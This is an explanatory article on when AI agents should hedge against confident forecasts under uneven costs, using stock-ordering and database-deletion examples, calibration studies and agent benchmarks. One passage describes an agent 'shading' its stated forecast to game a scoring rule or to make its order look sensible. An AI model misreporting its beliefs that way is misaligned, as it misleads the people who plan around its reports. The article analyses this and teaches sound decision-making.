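# When an AI agent should hedge against its own confident predictions under asymmetric costs

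## Acting on a forecast when one kind of mistake costs more

Hedging means accepting a small loss in the most likely case to avoid a much larger loss in a less likely one. A household hedges when it buys fire insurance, and so does a traveller who leaves for the airport an hour earlier than the usual traffic requires. When to hedge, and how much to give up to do so, are old questions in decision theory, the study of how to choose between actions with uncertain results. They now matter in practice for AI agents, which are programs, usually built around a language model, that place orders, trade or change software with little supervision. An agent works for a principal, the person or organisation that bears the losses from its mistakes. Even when an agent is nearly sure what will happen, it can serve its principal better by not acting as if it were certain.

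### The ordering example

An agent orders stock for a shop that has been selling 100 units of one product a week. The agent estimates a 90% chance that demand will drop to 60 next week and a 10% chance that it will stay at 100. Each unit the shop is short costs $20, and each unit left over at the end of the week costs $1. The shelf is empty, and the agent must choose one order now.

Ordering 100 units has a lower expected cost than ordering 60, even though demand will probably drop to 60. An order's expected cost is the sum of each outcome's cost multiplied by its probability. If demand drops, an order of 60 costs nothing. If demand stays at 100, the shop is 40 units short and loses 40 × $20 = $800. A 10% chance of losing $800 is an expected cost of $80. An order of 100 leaves 40 units over if demand drops, which costs $40, and a 90% chance of losing $40 is an expected cost of $36.

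| Order | Cost if demand drops to 60 (90%) | Cost if demand stays at 100 (10%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | $0 | $800 | $80 |
| 80 | $20 | $400 | $58 |
| 100 | $40 | $0 | $36 |

The best order is 100 units. Each unit from the 61st to the 100th will probably sit on the shelf, which costs 90 cents on average, but it has a one-in-ten chance of preventing a $20 shortage, which is worth $2 on average. Units beyond the 100th can't prevent a shortage.

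So the agent should order as if demand will stay the same, even though it believes demand will very probably fall. In nine such weeks out of ten, the order will look like a mistake afterwards. If ten weeks match the forecast exactly, ordering 100 every week wastes $40 in each of the nine weeks when demand falls, for a total of $360, while ordering 60 every week loses $800 in the one week when it doesn't.

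The two prices come from *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026), which tests AI agents by having language models run a simulated import business for 26 weeks. The business pays $20 for each unit of unmet demand and $1 for each unit held for a week. The simulation also includes shipping fees, slow deliveries and port congestion, which the one-week example leaves out. Costs like these are called asymmetric because they differ with the direction of the error. Operations researchers call the one-week version the newsvendor problem, after a seller who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one.

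### Forecasts, confidence and calibration

*Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018) treats a forecast as the full set of probabilities, though in ordinary speech the word often means a single number, such as demand of 60. In the paper's view, drawing any single number from those probabilities is a decision that depends on what errors cost. By this definition, the ordering agent's forecast is "90% for 60, 10% for 100". Its confidence is 90%, the probability it gives to the most likely outcome.

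The stricter view matters because the agent, asked for one "best prediction" of demand, could defend three different answers from the same beliefs. Sixty is the most likely value and also minimizes the average size of the error. Sixty-four is the mean (0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 100), which is the best answer if the penalty grows with the square of the error. One hundred is the best answer if a unit short costs twenty times as much as a unit over.

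A well-informed forecaster can score worse than a naive one when the scoring rule favors a different quantity from the one forecast. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated a volatile asset price and compared a statistician, who knew the process behind the price and always predicted its true mean, with a pessimist, who predicted 0.05 every day. The pessimist had a slightly lower average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, because absolute error favors predictions of the median and the statistician was predicting the mean. Gneiting recommends telling forecasters in advance either the scoring rule or the quantity wanted.

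The standard method he describes for decisions in general is to start with the probabilities, list the possible actions, write down the loss for every pairing of action and outcome, and choose the action with the lowest expected loss. The ordering calculation followed these steps. The method keeps probabilities and losses separate until the last step, where they are combined to calculate the expected loss.

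The result still depends on whether the agent's 90% is well calibrated. By the usual test, given in Dawid (1982), *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, a forecaster is well calibrated if, in the long run, 30% of the events given a 30% chance happen. For the ordering agent, nine in ten of the drops it forecasts at 90% should happen. Real forecasters can miss this by a wide margin. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, checked 14 months of forecasts for 42 places in the United States. When the channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained 5.5% of the time, although its near-term forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated. Bickel and Kim suspected that the errors came from editing software that adjusted the percentages automatically when forecasters changed the description of the weather.

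Calibration is an easy standard to meet. Dawid notes that a forecaster who gave the long-run frequency of rain every day would meet it.

### Hedging an order and shading a forecast

Ordering 100 is a hedge. It does $40 worse than ordering 60 if the predicted drop occurs and $800 better if it doesn't. The hedge doesn't change the forecast, so if the shop's owner asks about next week, the agent should still say that a drop is 90% likely.

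Bhattacharjya and Marinescu (2022), in *Hedging as Reward Augmentation in Probabilistic Graphical Models*, want machine agents to hedge well in areas beyond finance, but they define a hedge more narrowly, as an extra reward tied to an uncertain event. An oil driller might hedge with a stake in airline shares, which tend to rise when oil falls. They subtract what the stake is worth by itself and count only the benefit of offsetting the existing risk. They prove that, with the agent's other decisions held fixed, this benefit is zero for a risk-neutral agent, one that cares only about the average result. The ordering agent is also risk-neutral, but its hedge saves $44 on average, entirely because its costs are uneven. In the wider sense of the word, then, a risk-neutral agent can have good reason to hedge.

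Weather forecasters use "hedging" in a different and less respectable sense. Wilson and Ebert, in *What does "hedging" a forecast mean*, trace this sense to the meteorologists Allan Murphy and Edward Epstein, who applied the word to any case in which a forecaster's published forecast differs from their judgment. In Wilson and Ebert's example, a forecaster believes an event has a 50% chance and announces 20%. "Shading" is a clearer name for this. An agent that reports a 90% chance that demand will drop, instead of a flat "demand will drop", is not shading if it believes 90%. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast*, treated the match between judgment and forecast as a separate kind of goodness, distinct from accuracy and from usefulness to decision-makers.

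Bad scoring is one cause of shading, which Jolliffe's *Playing the score* treats as a way of gaming the measure. Suppose the shop's owner grades the agent by the absolute difference between its stated probability of a drop and what happened, counting a drop as 1 and no drop as 0, with low scores best. If the agent believes 90% and reports 90%, its expected score is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. If it reports 100%, its expected score is 0.10, so it does better by claiming false certainty. Squaring the differences, which gives the Brier score, reverses the ranking, with an expected score of 0.09 for the honest report and 0.10 for the false one. Statisticians call a score proper when a forecaster can do no better, on average, than to report its true belief.

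Shading can also start from good intentions. An agent that wants its order to look sensible might tell everyone, including the person who plans the shop's staffing, that demand will stay at 100. For staffing, an error costs about $1 a unit in either direction, in idle hours or in overtime. Under the agent's real forecast, staffing for 60 has an expected cost of 0.1 × $40 = $4, and staffing for 100 has an expected cost of $36. The planner staffs for 100 because of what the agent said, which raises the shop's expected cost by $32. If the agent had shared its real forecast, the planner could have staffed for 60 while the agent kept its order the same.

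*An Empirical Analysis of Forecast Sharing in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain* (Terwiesch, Ren and colleagues, 2005) covers more than 3,000 orders between one large chipmaker and 78 equipment suppliers over two years. The chipmaker sent its suppliers non-binding "soft orders" long in advance, on average far more than it later turned into purchases. Suppliers that had suffered many cancellations became less willing to set capacity aside and delivered later. The chipmaker inflated its soft orders even more for suppliers with poor delivery records.

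*Imputed Cost in Semiconductor Industry* (2012) inferred a supplier's costs from its behaviour in the same industry. Assuming the supplier acted rationally, it treated a cancellation as about twice as costly as a delay, and holding stock as about three times as costly as a delay. The supplier largely ignored the early forecasts. A soft order is partly a statement of intent, so it is only loosely comparable to a shaded probability. But, as one would expect, after enough inflated forecasts the recipients stopped acting on any of them, including the accurate ones.

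### The same order for a worse reason

We can't tell why an agent ordered 100 units from the order alone. A second agent with the same forecast, a 90% chance of a drop, might order 100 only because the shop has been selling that many. If each unit short costs $20, this habit happens to produce the right order.

If the cost of a shortage falls to $2 per unit, ordering 60 has an expected cost of 0.1 × 40 × $2 = $8, while the expected cost of ordering 100 is still $36. The hedging agent switches to 60. If the second agent keeps ordering 100, it is present-anchoring, meaning that it sticks to the action that suits the present state even though its own forecast and the costs favour another. The basic way to tell the two agents apart is to change the costs while keeping the forecast fixed.

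Some evidence suggests that language models have a similar tendency. *AIM-Bench* (2025) had models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 manage inventories and, according to Deb and Krishnan, found human-like biases in their orders, including anchoring on demand. This resembles present-anchoring but doesn't prove it, because a model can anchor on a demand figure without having a forecast that contradicts it. To detect present-anchoring, a tester needs to know what the agent predicted when it ordered. Deb and Krishnan therefore require a written rationale with every weekly order and grade it separately from the costs.

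### Why AI agents raise the question

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate*, point out that every time an agent calls a tool or commits a change to software, it implicitly chooses to act rather than escalate the decision to a person. They model that choice with two separate inputs: the agent's estimate of its chance of being right, and the cost of an error relative to the cost of a person's time.

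Tests by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju suggest that both inputs need checking. Eight models predicted outcomes such as loan approvals and hotel cancellations, then decided whether to act on their predictions. Based on how readily the models acted, the researchers estimated that the models overrated their own accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. A model's confidence also did not reliably predict its caution, since some overconfident models escalated most of the time. Several of the eight models were small, and newer ones have since overtaken the rest, so this rate may not hold for the best agents of late 2026. The hidden choice remains however good the model is, and an agent that places thousands of orders can repeat the same error thousands of times before anyone checks.

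### Three grounds for a hedge

At 90% confidence, the uneven costs are enough to justify hedging with the order for 100. This holds even if the agent fully trusts its probabilities and considers only the average outcome.

If the agent's confidence rises to 97%, ordering 60 becomes the cheaper choice, with an expected cost of 0.03 × $800 = $24, against 0.97 × $40 = $38.80 for ordering 100. At these prices, the switch comes at a little over 95%. The agent could still have reason to order 100. It might doubt the 97%. If the drops it forecast at 97% in the past came only 90% of the time, the better estimates are the original $80 and $36, and 100 is again the cheaper order. Or its principal might be unable to bear a large loss. A shop with $500 in the bank may not survive losing $800 in a week, and its owner could sensibly pay an average of $14.80 a week to rule that out. If the 97% is sound and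 the shop can absorb the loss, ordering 100 is over-hedging, because the protection is worth less than the $14.80 a week it costs.

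## When expected value says not to act on the likeliest outcome

At the prices in the ordering example, the agent should switch from 100 units to 60 once its confidence in a drop passes a little over 95%. That threshold depends on the two costs, not on the owner's attitude to risk. The same calculation applies to any choice between acting on the most likely outcome and holding back.

### The cost threshold

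Call the agent's confidence p. Let L be the loss from acting on the likeliest outcome when it doesn't occur, and C the loss from holding back when it does. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × L, and holding back has an expected cost of p × C. Acting is cheaper when the first is smaller than the second, which rearranges to:

p > L / (L + C)

The right-hand side is the cost threshold. For the ordering agent, L is the $800 at stake in ordering 60 and C is the $40 at stake in ordering 100, so the threshold is 800/840, or about 95.2%.

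Only the ratio of the two losses matters, so the rule can also be stated as odds. The agent should act when its odds of being right are better than L to C. The ordering agent needs odds better than 20 to 1, but 90% confidence is only 9 to 1.

| L ÷ C | Confidence needed to act |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 20 | 95.2% |
| 99 | 99% |
| 999 | 99.9% |

When there are two possible outcomes, always acting on the likelier one is the best policy only in the top row, but much software does it anyway. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a documentation page for the popular machine-learning library scikit-learn, warns users that the library's default cut-off of 50% is probably wrong for their task. In its example, lending to a bad borrower costs five times as much as turning away a good one, so the lender should approve a loan only when it is more than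 83.3% sure of repayment.

### Weather, fraud and unanswered questions

Meteorologists have used a version of this rule for decades. Carter (1972), in *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies*, credits it to Thompson and Brier (1955), and Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces the underlying model to Ångström in 1922. In this "cost-loss" model, someone can pay for protection against bad weather or risk a larger loss. They pay for protection whether or not the weather turns bad, so they should buy it whenever the chance of bad weather exceeds the price of protection divided by the loss.

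Real ratios tend to be low. Richardson lists 0.125 for gritting winter roads, 0.03 for drying raisins and, from a 1977 paper by Murphy, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards. An orchard owner with a ratio of 0.02 should leave the trees unprotected only when at least 98% sure of good weather. When the chance of bad weather is just above 2%, the owner should pay for protection even though it will usually turn out to be unnecessary. In *The boy who cried wolf*, Roulston and Smith apply the model to the fable and suggest that the boy's mistake may have been to overestimate the villagers' rationality. If running to the hillside costs a twentieth of what the flock is worth, the villagers should keep coming even when only one alarm in ten is real.

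Because thresholds differ between people, a forecast that names only the likelier weather serves some of them badly. Carter notes that issuing such a forecast implicitly assumes a user whose protection costs half the loss. Richardson tested this with five-day rain forecasts for the northern hemisphere outside the tropics in the winter of 2001–02. The yes-or-no forecast had no value for users with cost-loss ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6. Probability forecasts had value for a much wider range of users if each applied their own threshold, but much of that gain was lost if everyone used the same one.

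The threshold can also change between cases within a single job. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank deciding whether to approve card payments. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. Refusing a legitimate payment annoys the customer, which Elkan values as a $20 loss, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. For a $1,000 payment, L is $1,020 and C is $40, so the bank should approve only if it is more than 96.2% confident that the payment is legitimate. For a $50 payment, L is $70 and C is $21, and the threshold falls to 76.9%. If a payment is 90% likely to be legitimate, the bank should therefore approve it at $50 but refuse it at $1,000.

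Elkan recommends training such a system on the data as they are, then applying the costs to its probabilities. The common alternative is to add or remove training examples until the system favours the less harmful mistake, which builds one set of costs into its probabilities.

A language model can answer a question or decline to. If a right answer scores 1, declining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −λ, then L is λ and C is 1, so the model should answer only when its confidence is above λ/(1 + λ). *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) derives this threshold and the expected loss from ignoring it. An agent that acts below the threshold, or holds back above it, loses on average the gap between its confidence and the threshold multiplied by L + C, so a wrong choice near the threshold loses little. The ordering agent, at 90% confidence, is about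 5.24 percentage points below its threshold, so ordering 60 would lose it an average of 5.24% of $840, or about $44.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) runs the formula in the other direction. It proposes that tests tell a model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and then charge t/(1 − t) for each mistake. A threshold of 90% implies a penalty of 9, and one of 75% implies a penalty of 3. (The paper prints 2 for the second case, which would put the break-even point at 67%.)

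The rule is much older than language models. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) attributes it to Chow (1970), who studied when a classifier should reject a case instead of labelling it. In *Answer or Abstain*, Jiang (2026) shows how much abstaining can help a system that must learn from examples both what to answer and when to abstain. With two possible answers and a threshold of 50% or less, abstaining gives no gain, since the better guess is right at least half the time. At a threshold of 90%, it can cut the expected loss at most fivefold. The reduction is much smaller on some learning tasks, because abstaining helps only as far as the system can tell its doubtful cases from its safe ones.

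The rule for escalating to a person looks different. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that their agent should act only when its confidence exceeds 1 minus the ratio of the cost of the person's time to the cost of an error. If an error costs 4 and a review costs 1, the threshold is 75%. L/(L + C) gives the same threshold if both costs are measured from the same baseline, which Elkan warns is necessary. The review costs 1 even when the agent would have been wrong, so acting wrongly is only 3 worse than escalating, and 3/(3 + 1) is 75%. Using 4 instead of 3 would wrongly give 80%. The 75% threshold assumes that the reviewer is always right. If reviewers get 5% of these cases wrong, escalating prevents fewer errors and the threshold drops to 70%.

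### How large the hedge should be

Many actions can be taken to different degrees, and always adding the same amount of caution can cost more than adding none. Carter tested several strategies on five-hour forecasts of cloud height for aircraft at Seattle, from September 1965 to March 1966. One "play it safe" strategy, which prepared for conditions one category worse than the forecast, cost 13.2% of the losses that protection could address. Preparing for the most likely category cost 10.9%. Choosing the action with the lowest expected cost did best of the usable strategies, at 10.3%, while perfect forecasts would have cost 7.8%. The improvement over preparing for the most likely category is small, and the cost scale was a rough estimate from aircraft operators, but the "play it safe" strategy came last for visibility forecasts too.

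For stock, the newsvendor rule gives the right amount. *AIM-Bench* traces the problem to Arrow, Harris and Marschak (1951), in *Optimal Inventory Policy*. The rule comes from considering one unit at a time. Write c_u for the cost of being one unit short and c_o for the cost of having one unit left over. Adding a unit to an order of q saves c_u if demand exceeds q, and wastes c_o if it doesn't. The agent should keep adding units while the expected saving is larger, and stop where:

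probability that demand is at most q = c_u / (c_u + c_o)

The right-hand side, called the critical ratio, is the cost threshold again, with c_u in place of L and c_o in place of C. The agent should order the matching quantile of the forecast, which is the level that demand has that probability of not exceeding. When c_u is $20 and c_o is $1, the ratio is 20/21, so the agent should order enough to cover demand with a probability of about 95.2%. In the original example, 60 units cover demand with a probability of only 90%, so the agent should order 100.

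A smoother forecast gives a smaller hedge. Suppose demand follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4. The best order covers demand with a probability of about 95.2%, which puts it 1.67 standard deviations above the mean, at 20 + 1.67 × 4, or about 26.7 units. Ordering 20, the most likely amount, has an expected cost of about $33.50, compared with about $8.30 for ordering 26.7. Doubling the standard deviation doubles the buffer above the mean to about 13.3 units.

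*One Global Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), a report on the winning entry in a retail stock-control contest, also adds a buffer to a point forecast and increases it with the estimated spread. When the two costs are equal, the critical ratio is 50% and the buffer disappears. In *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol designed an ordering rule with a term for uncertainty about future stock. Adding that term to an established policy lowered costs in all 19 settings tested, by 0.447% on average. The established policy already aims for a stock target fitted to the costs, so this small gain reflects only the benefit of letting the buffer vary.

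Uneven costs don't always change the best action. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare, a shop buys Christmas ornaments for $55, sells them for $80 and clears leftovers at $40. Each ornament it is short costs it $25, and each one left over costs it $15. This gives a critical ratio of 62.5%, so the shop should order the smallest quantity with at least a 62.5% chance of meeting demand. That quantity is 7, because demand has a 45% chance of being at most 6 and a 75% chance of being at most 7. Seven is also the likeliest demand, and it would be the right order if the two costs were equal.

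The newsvendor rule charges the same for every missing unit. Sometimes the tenth missing unit does far more harm than the first, as when a hospital runs short of blood. The LINEX loss describes costs of this kind. Hal Varian introduced it in *A Bayesian Approach to Real Estate Assessment* (1975), where valuing a house too high could lead to an expensive appeal and valuing it too low lost a little tax. If s is the number of units short, with a negative s for units left over, the loss is:

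b × (e^(ks) − ks − 1)

Here b sets the scale and k sets how lopsided the costs are. When k is positive, the loss grows exponentially with a shortage and roughly linearly with a surplus. With b at $1 and k at 0.5, being 10 units short costs about $142 and having 10 left over costs about $4.

The order with the lowest expected loss is (1/k) × ln E[e^(kD)], where D is demand and E is the average over the forecast. For a normal forecast this simplifies to the mean plus kσ²/2, where σ is the standard deviation. With a mean of 20, a standard deviation of 4 and k at 0.5, the best order is 24. If the standard deviation doubles to 8, the buffer above the mean quadruples, from 4 units to 16, while the newsvendor buffer only doubles. An agent that uses the newsvendor rule when its costs are closer to LINEX will therefore hedge too little when its forecast is least certain.

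### When no hedge is due

If the cost of an error grows with its square, equally in both directions, the agent can ignore its uncertainty and plan for the mean of its forecast. The expected cost of ordering q units is then (q − mean)² plus the variance of demand, and the order size doesn't affect the variance.

Herbert Simon extended this to sequences of decisions in *Dynamic Programming Under Uncertainty with a Quadratic Criterion Function* (1956), and Henri Theil generalized it in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning* (1957). Under certainty equivalence, the best action now is the one the agent would choose if every uncertain quantity were known to equal its mean. Besides quadratic costs, this requires linear dynamics, meaning that next week's state is a weighted sum of this week's state and the agent's action. It also requires additive noise, meaning random shocks that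 are added to that sum and don't depend on the action.

Even then, the agent plans for the mean (64 in the ordering example), not the most likely outcome (60). When the forecast is symmetrical with a single peak, the two are the same and the agent doesn't need to hedge.

Stock control doesn't meet these conditions. A shop's stock follows a linear rule only until the shelf is empty, and costs of $20 in one direction and $1 in the other are far from symmetric and quadratic. The conditions also often fail when an action's effect is uncertain. William Brainard showed in *Uncertainty and the Effectiveness of Policy* (1967) that a policymaker with quadratic costs should usually do less in this case than the average effect suggests. Suppose an agent wants to close a gap of 10 units, and each unit of effort closes one unit on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best effort is 10/(1 + 0.5²),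 or 8, because each extra unit of effort also adds uncertainty.

### Actions that can't be undone

The comparisons so far have been between two actions taken now, but often the agent can also wait. When an action is irreversible, the option to wait can greatly raise the threshold for acting. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, 1974) considers whether to develop wild land, and *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Claude Henry, 1974) studies irreversible investment. Both papers find that a planner who looks only at average benefits will commit too readily, because committing gives up the chance to use what the planner learns later. Economists call the value of that chance option value, and it exists even for a planner who isn't risk-averse.

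An agent looking after a company's computer systems faces the same problem when it finds a database that seems abandoned. If nobody uses the database, deleting it now saves $10 a week for the next 60 weeks, or $600 in total, but if somebody does, the deletion costs $5,000. The agent can find out whether it is used by waiting a week, and deleting an unused database then would still save $590.

| Confidence that the database is unused | Keep it forever | Delete it now | Wait a week, then decide |
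|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | $0 | −$240 | $501.50 |
| 95% | $0 | $320 | $560.50 |
| 99% | $0 | $544 | $584.10 |
| 99.9% | $0 | $594.40 | $589.41 |

If the only alternative were to keep the database forever, the agent should delete it when it is more than 5,000/5,600, or about 89.3%, sure that the database is unused. If the agent can wait a week instead, deleting now is better only above 5,000/5,010, or about 99.8%. The threshold rises because C, the cost of keeping an unused database, falls from $600 to $10. An agent that is 95% sure and considers only "delete" and "keep" will delete, which on average costs $240.50 more than waiting.

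The $600 doesn't appear in the second threshold. If the savings ran for 600 weeks instead of 60, the threshold for deleting instead of keeping forever would fall to 45.5%, but the one for deleting instead of waiting would stay at 99.8%. Ben Bernanke, in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1983), called this the "bad news principle". Whether to commit now or later depends on how bad the bad news could be and what the delay costs. The size of the good outcome doesn't affect the choice, because waiting a week gives up hardly any of it.

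Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business investment in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). In one example, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year. A widget sells for $200 now, and next year the price will move permanently to $300 or $100, with equal chances. At 10% interest, building now is worth $600 on average, while waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $773.

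Waiting is valuable only if the agent will learn something. Suppose a database still in use is accessed about once a quarter, so the chance of seeing any use in a given week is only one in thirteen. Waiting another week would then prevent only a thirteenth of mistaken deletions, and the confidence needed to delete immediately falls from 99.8% to about 97.5%. An agent that starts at 95% should delete the database after nine weeks without use, because its confidence will then have passed that threshold. Each further week of waiting would cost more than it is worth.

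### Waiting, asking, partial steps and insurance

Suppose the database's owner can say for certain whether anyone uses it, and getting an answer costs $30 in staff time. A backup would cost $15 and reduce the loss from a wrong deletion from $5,000 to $100. The options compare as follows for an agent that is 95% sure.

| Option | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Delete now | $320 |
| Ask the owner, then decide | $540 |
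| Make a backup, then delete | $550 |
| Wait a week, then decide | $560.50 |

All three hedges are far better than deleting at once, and the differences between them depend on how much delay costs. If the database cost $50 a week for 12 weeks, deleting it would still save $600, but waiting would be worth only $522.50 and would rank last of the three. Delay also matters when the hedge itself becomes more expensive with time. In the import business simulated by Deb and Krishnan, sea freight costs $4 a unit and takes three weeks, while air freight costs $15 and arrives the following week. Leaving aside storage and any later use, a unit sent by sea pays for itself if it has more than a 20% chance of preventing a $20 shortage, while a unit sent by air needs more than a 75% chance.

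Information is worth most when the agent's confidence is near its threshold. In the ordering example, a report that revealed next week's demand would remove the expected cost of the best order. At 90% confidence that cost is $36, so a $30 report is worth buying. At 97% it is $24, so the same report would cost more than it saves. Information costs about this much in the simulated business, where the agent can learn the true state of a shipping canal for $30 and that of a supplier for $25. An agent that buys such reports every week, whatever its confidence, will sometimes pay more than the reports can save.

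When costs rise linearly with the size of the step, the expected value of a partial step is only a weighted average of the values of doing nothing and acting fully. Deleting one of two equally valuable halves of the database would be worth $160, half as much as deleting it all. A partial step helps when large errors cost disproportionately more than small ones, when the action has an uncertain effect, or when the step itself is informative. For example, cutting off access for a day can prompt a forgotten user to come forward, and the agent can restore access in minutes.

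*Prediction Machines, Insurance, and Protection* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2022) distinguishes insurance, which makes a bad outcome less costly, from protection, which makes it less likely. The backup is a form of insurance, while moving any remaining users to another system before deleting would be protection. The paper takes this distinction from a 1972 paper by Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker and shows that each kind of hedge reduces the value of the other. Cutting the chance of a wrong deletion from 5% to 1% saves $200 on average without a backup, but $4 with one.

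In their model, prediction is a third way to manage risk. It can replace the other two if it is accurate enough, but moderately accurate predictions can increase the need for insurance. For example, a company that never deletes databases has no reason to insure against wrong deletions until it lets an agent delete them based on predictions. Agrawal and colleagues also find that the larger the loss from one kind of mistake, the less an organization gains by replacing a fixed rule with predictions.

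## Telling hedging from anchoring on the present

When an agent orders 100 units for a shop that already sells 100 a week, the order can be a hedge or a habit. The habit counts as anchoring on the present if it meets two conditions. First, the agent's own forecast and the costs, including the cost of changing course, favour a different action, but the agent sticks with its present action or moves only part of the way to the better one. Second, the present is the cause, so the agent would act differently if the present were different but the forecast and costs were the same. No single order can prove anchoring, because the second condition concerns what the agent would do in other circumstances.

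### Present bias, stuck forecasts and lost time

Present bias means overvaluing rewards that come soon. In the ordering example, both kinds of cost fall at the end of the same week, so present bias can't affect the order. In other cases it can even push an agent to change course, for instance by leaving a reliable supplier for a discount today.

A preference for early rewards isn't always a mistake. In *Present-Focused Behavior as a Rational Adaptation to Precarity*, Mitra, Srinivasan and Srivastava simulated plans that yielded more the longer they ran, unless random shocks used up the planner's resources first. When the chance of a shock at each step rose from 5% to 30%, the best plan length fell from 1,000 steps to about 270 for a planner with few resources and about 570 for one with more. People playing a farming game also moved towards crops that produced returns sooner when they experienced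 such shocks.

A forecast can itself rely too heavily on past patterns. In *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think*, the forecasting company FutureSearch describes several failures by agents built on Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced. The European Union had amended its nuclear sanctions on Iran in February, April, July and September 2025, and an agent gave a 95% chance of another amendment between mid-October and the end of the year, but none came. The September package had completed a process tied to an October deadline. The agent noted this in its research but dismissed a long pause as contrary to the established pattern.

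An agent that acts on such a forecast may choose well given what it believes, so the forecast needs correcting. This kind of forecast can also extend a recent trend instead of favouring the present state. In another of FutureSearch's cases, the Argentine peso had lost 6.5% in five days, and the agent gave an 85% chance that the loss would reach 8% by the end of the year. The loss was about 5%. FutureSearch chose its examples from known failures and gives no error rate, though it reports seeing this error more often than the opposite one.

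An agent can also be wrong about what the present is. For example, it might read a sales report, sit idle for three weeks and then treat the report as current. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2026) studied this failure in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*. For 76 scenarios, they asked people whether an agent should answer at once or call a tool again, given the time that had passed. Even with timestamps, no model scored above 65% on a normalized measure of agreement with the human choices. Agents sometimes relied on old information and sometimes repeated a check they didn't need. Prompting helped most models only a little, while further training on the task looked more promising. Neither would necessarily fix anchoring, because an agent can know exactly what today's sales are and still give them too much weight.

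An agent that could look ahead but doesn't use that foresight is closer to anchoring on the present than to hedging. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave agents a simulator that predicted the results of their actions. Some agents called it in fewer than 1% of cases, and agents misused about 15% of the predictions they obtained. Qian and colleagues found that the agents mainly struggled with deciding when to simulate, interpreting the results and using them in later reasoning. These failures could leave an agent following its current plan by default, but the study didn't test for anchoring on the present.

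### The same tendency in people

The best-known demonstration of anchoring comes from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, and asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw 10 and 45 among people who saw 65. Psychologists measure the effect by dividing the difference between the estimates by the difference between the anchors (the numbers on the wheel), here 20/55, or 0.36. A value of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and 1 means the estimates moved as far as the anchor did. The wheel distorted the estimates themselves, so this experiment alone doesn't show anyone acting against their own forecast.

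*Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988) describes a questionnaire in which people decided how to invest an inheritance. Some were told they had received it as cash, and others that much of it was already in a particular investment and that the cost of changing was insignificant. More people chose an option when it was described as the existing one. Similarly, long-serving Harvard employees chose newly introduced health plans less often than recent hires did. The questionnaire is the cleaner evidence, because long-serving staff might have had good reasons to keep their doctors.

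*Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem with a Known Demand Distribution* (2000), by Maurice Schweitzer and Gérard Cachon, describes an experiment closer to the ordering example. People were told that demand was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. Each unit sold for 12, and cost 3 in one condition and 9 in the other. The best order was 225 at the lower cost and 75 at the higher cost, but people ordered about 177 and 134 on average. Both averages lie between the best order and mean demand of about 150. The higher cost should have reduced orders by 150 units, but it reduced them by about 43.

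A dislike of leftovers could explain why Schweitzer and Cachon's subjects sometimes ordered too little, but they also ordered too much when leftovers were expensive. A dislike of shortages could explain the high orders but not the low ones. Schweitzer and Cachon could rule out such explanations because they controlled both the costs and the probabilities. However, their subjects drifted towards the mean of the forecast, while an anchored agent drifts towards current sales. The two tendencies can't be told apart when current sales equal the mean.

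### One choice, two explanations

Suppose a tester sees only orders and sales. The agent orders 100 units every week, and the shop sells 60 in nine weeks out of ten. The agent may still be relying on an old figure, or it may be hedging correctly. At 90% confidence, 100 is the better order if a missing unit costs more than nine times as much as a spare one. This is an identification problem, meaning that two explanations predict the same data.

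Economists have the same difficulty with professional forecasters, whose predictions often miss in one direction. The usual test of a forecaster's rationality assumes that cost grows with the square of the error and is the same in both directions, so a rational forecaster's errors should average zero. If errors in one direction cost more, a rational forecaster should shift the published number the other way, and will then fail the test despite being rational.

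Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, replaced this assumption with a more flexible one. If e is the outcome minus the forecast, the loss is:

α × e² when the forecast was too low, and (1 − α) × e² when it was too high

α lies between 0 and 1, and 0.5 means that errors in either direction cost the same. If the formula used the absolute error instead of the squared error, it would give the newsvendor's cost, and α would be the critical ratio. The three economists' method, which also appears in their *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss* (2005), estimates the α that would make a series of forecasts rational.

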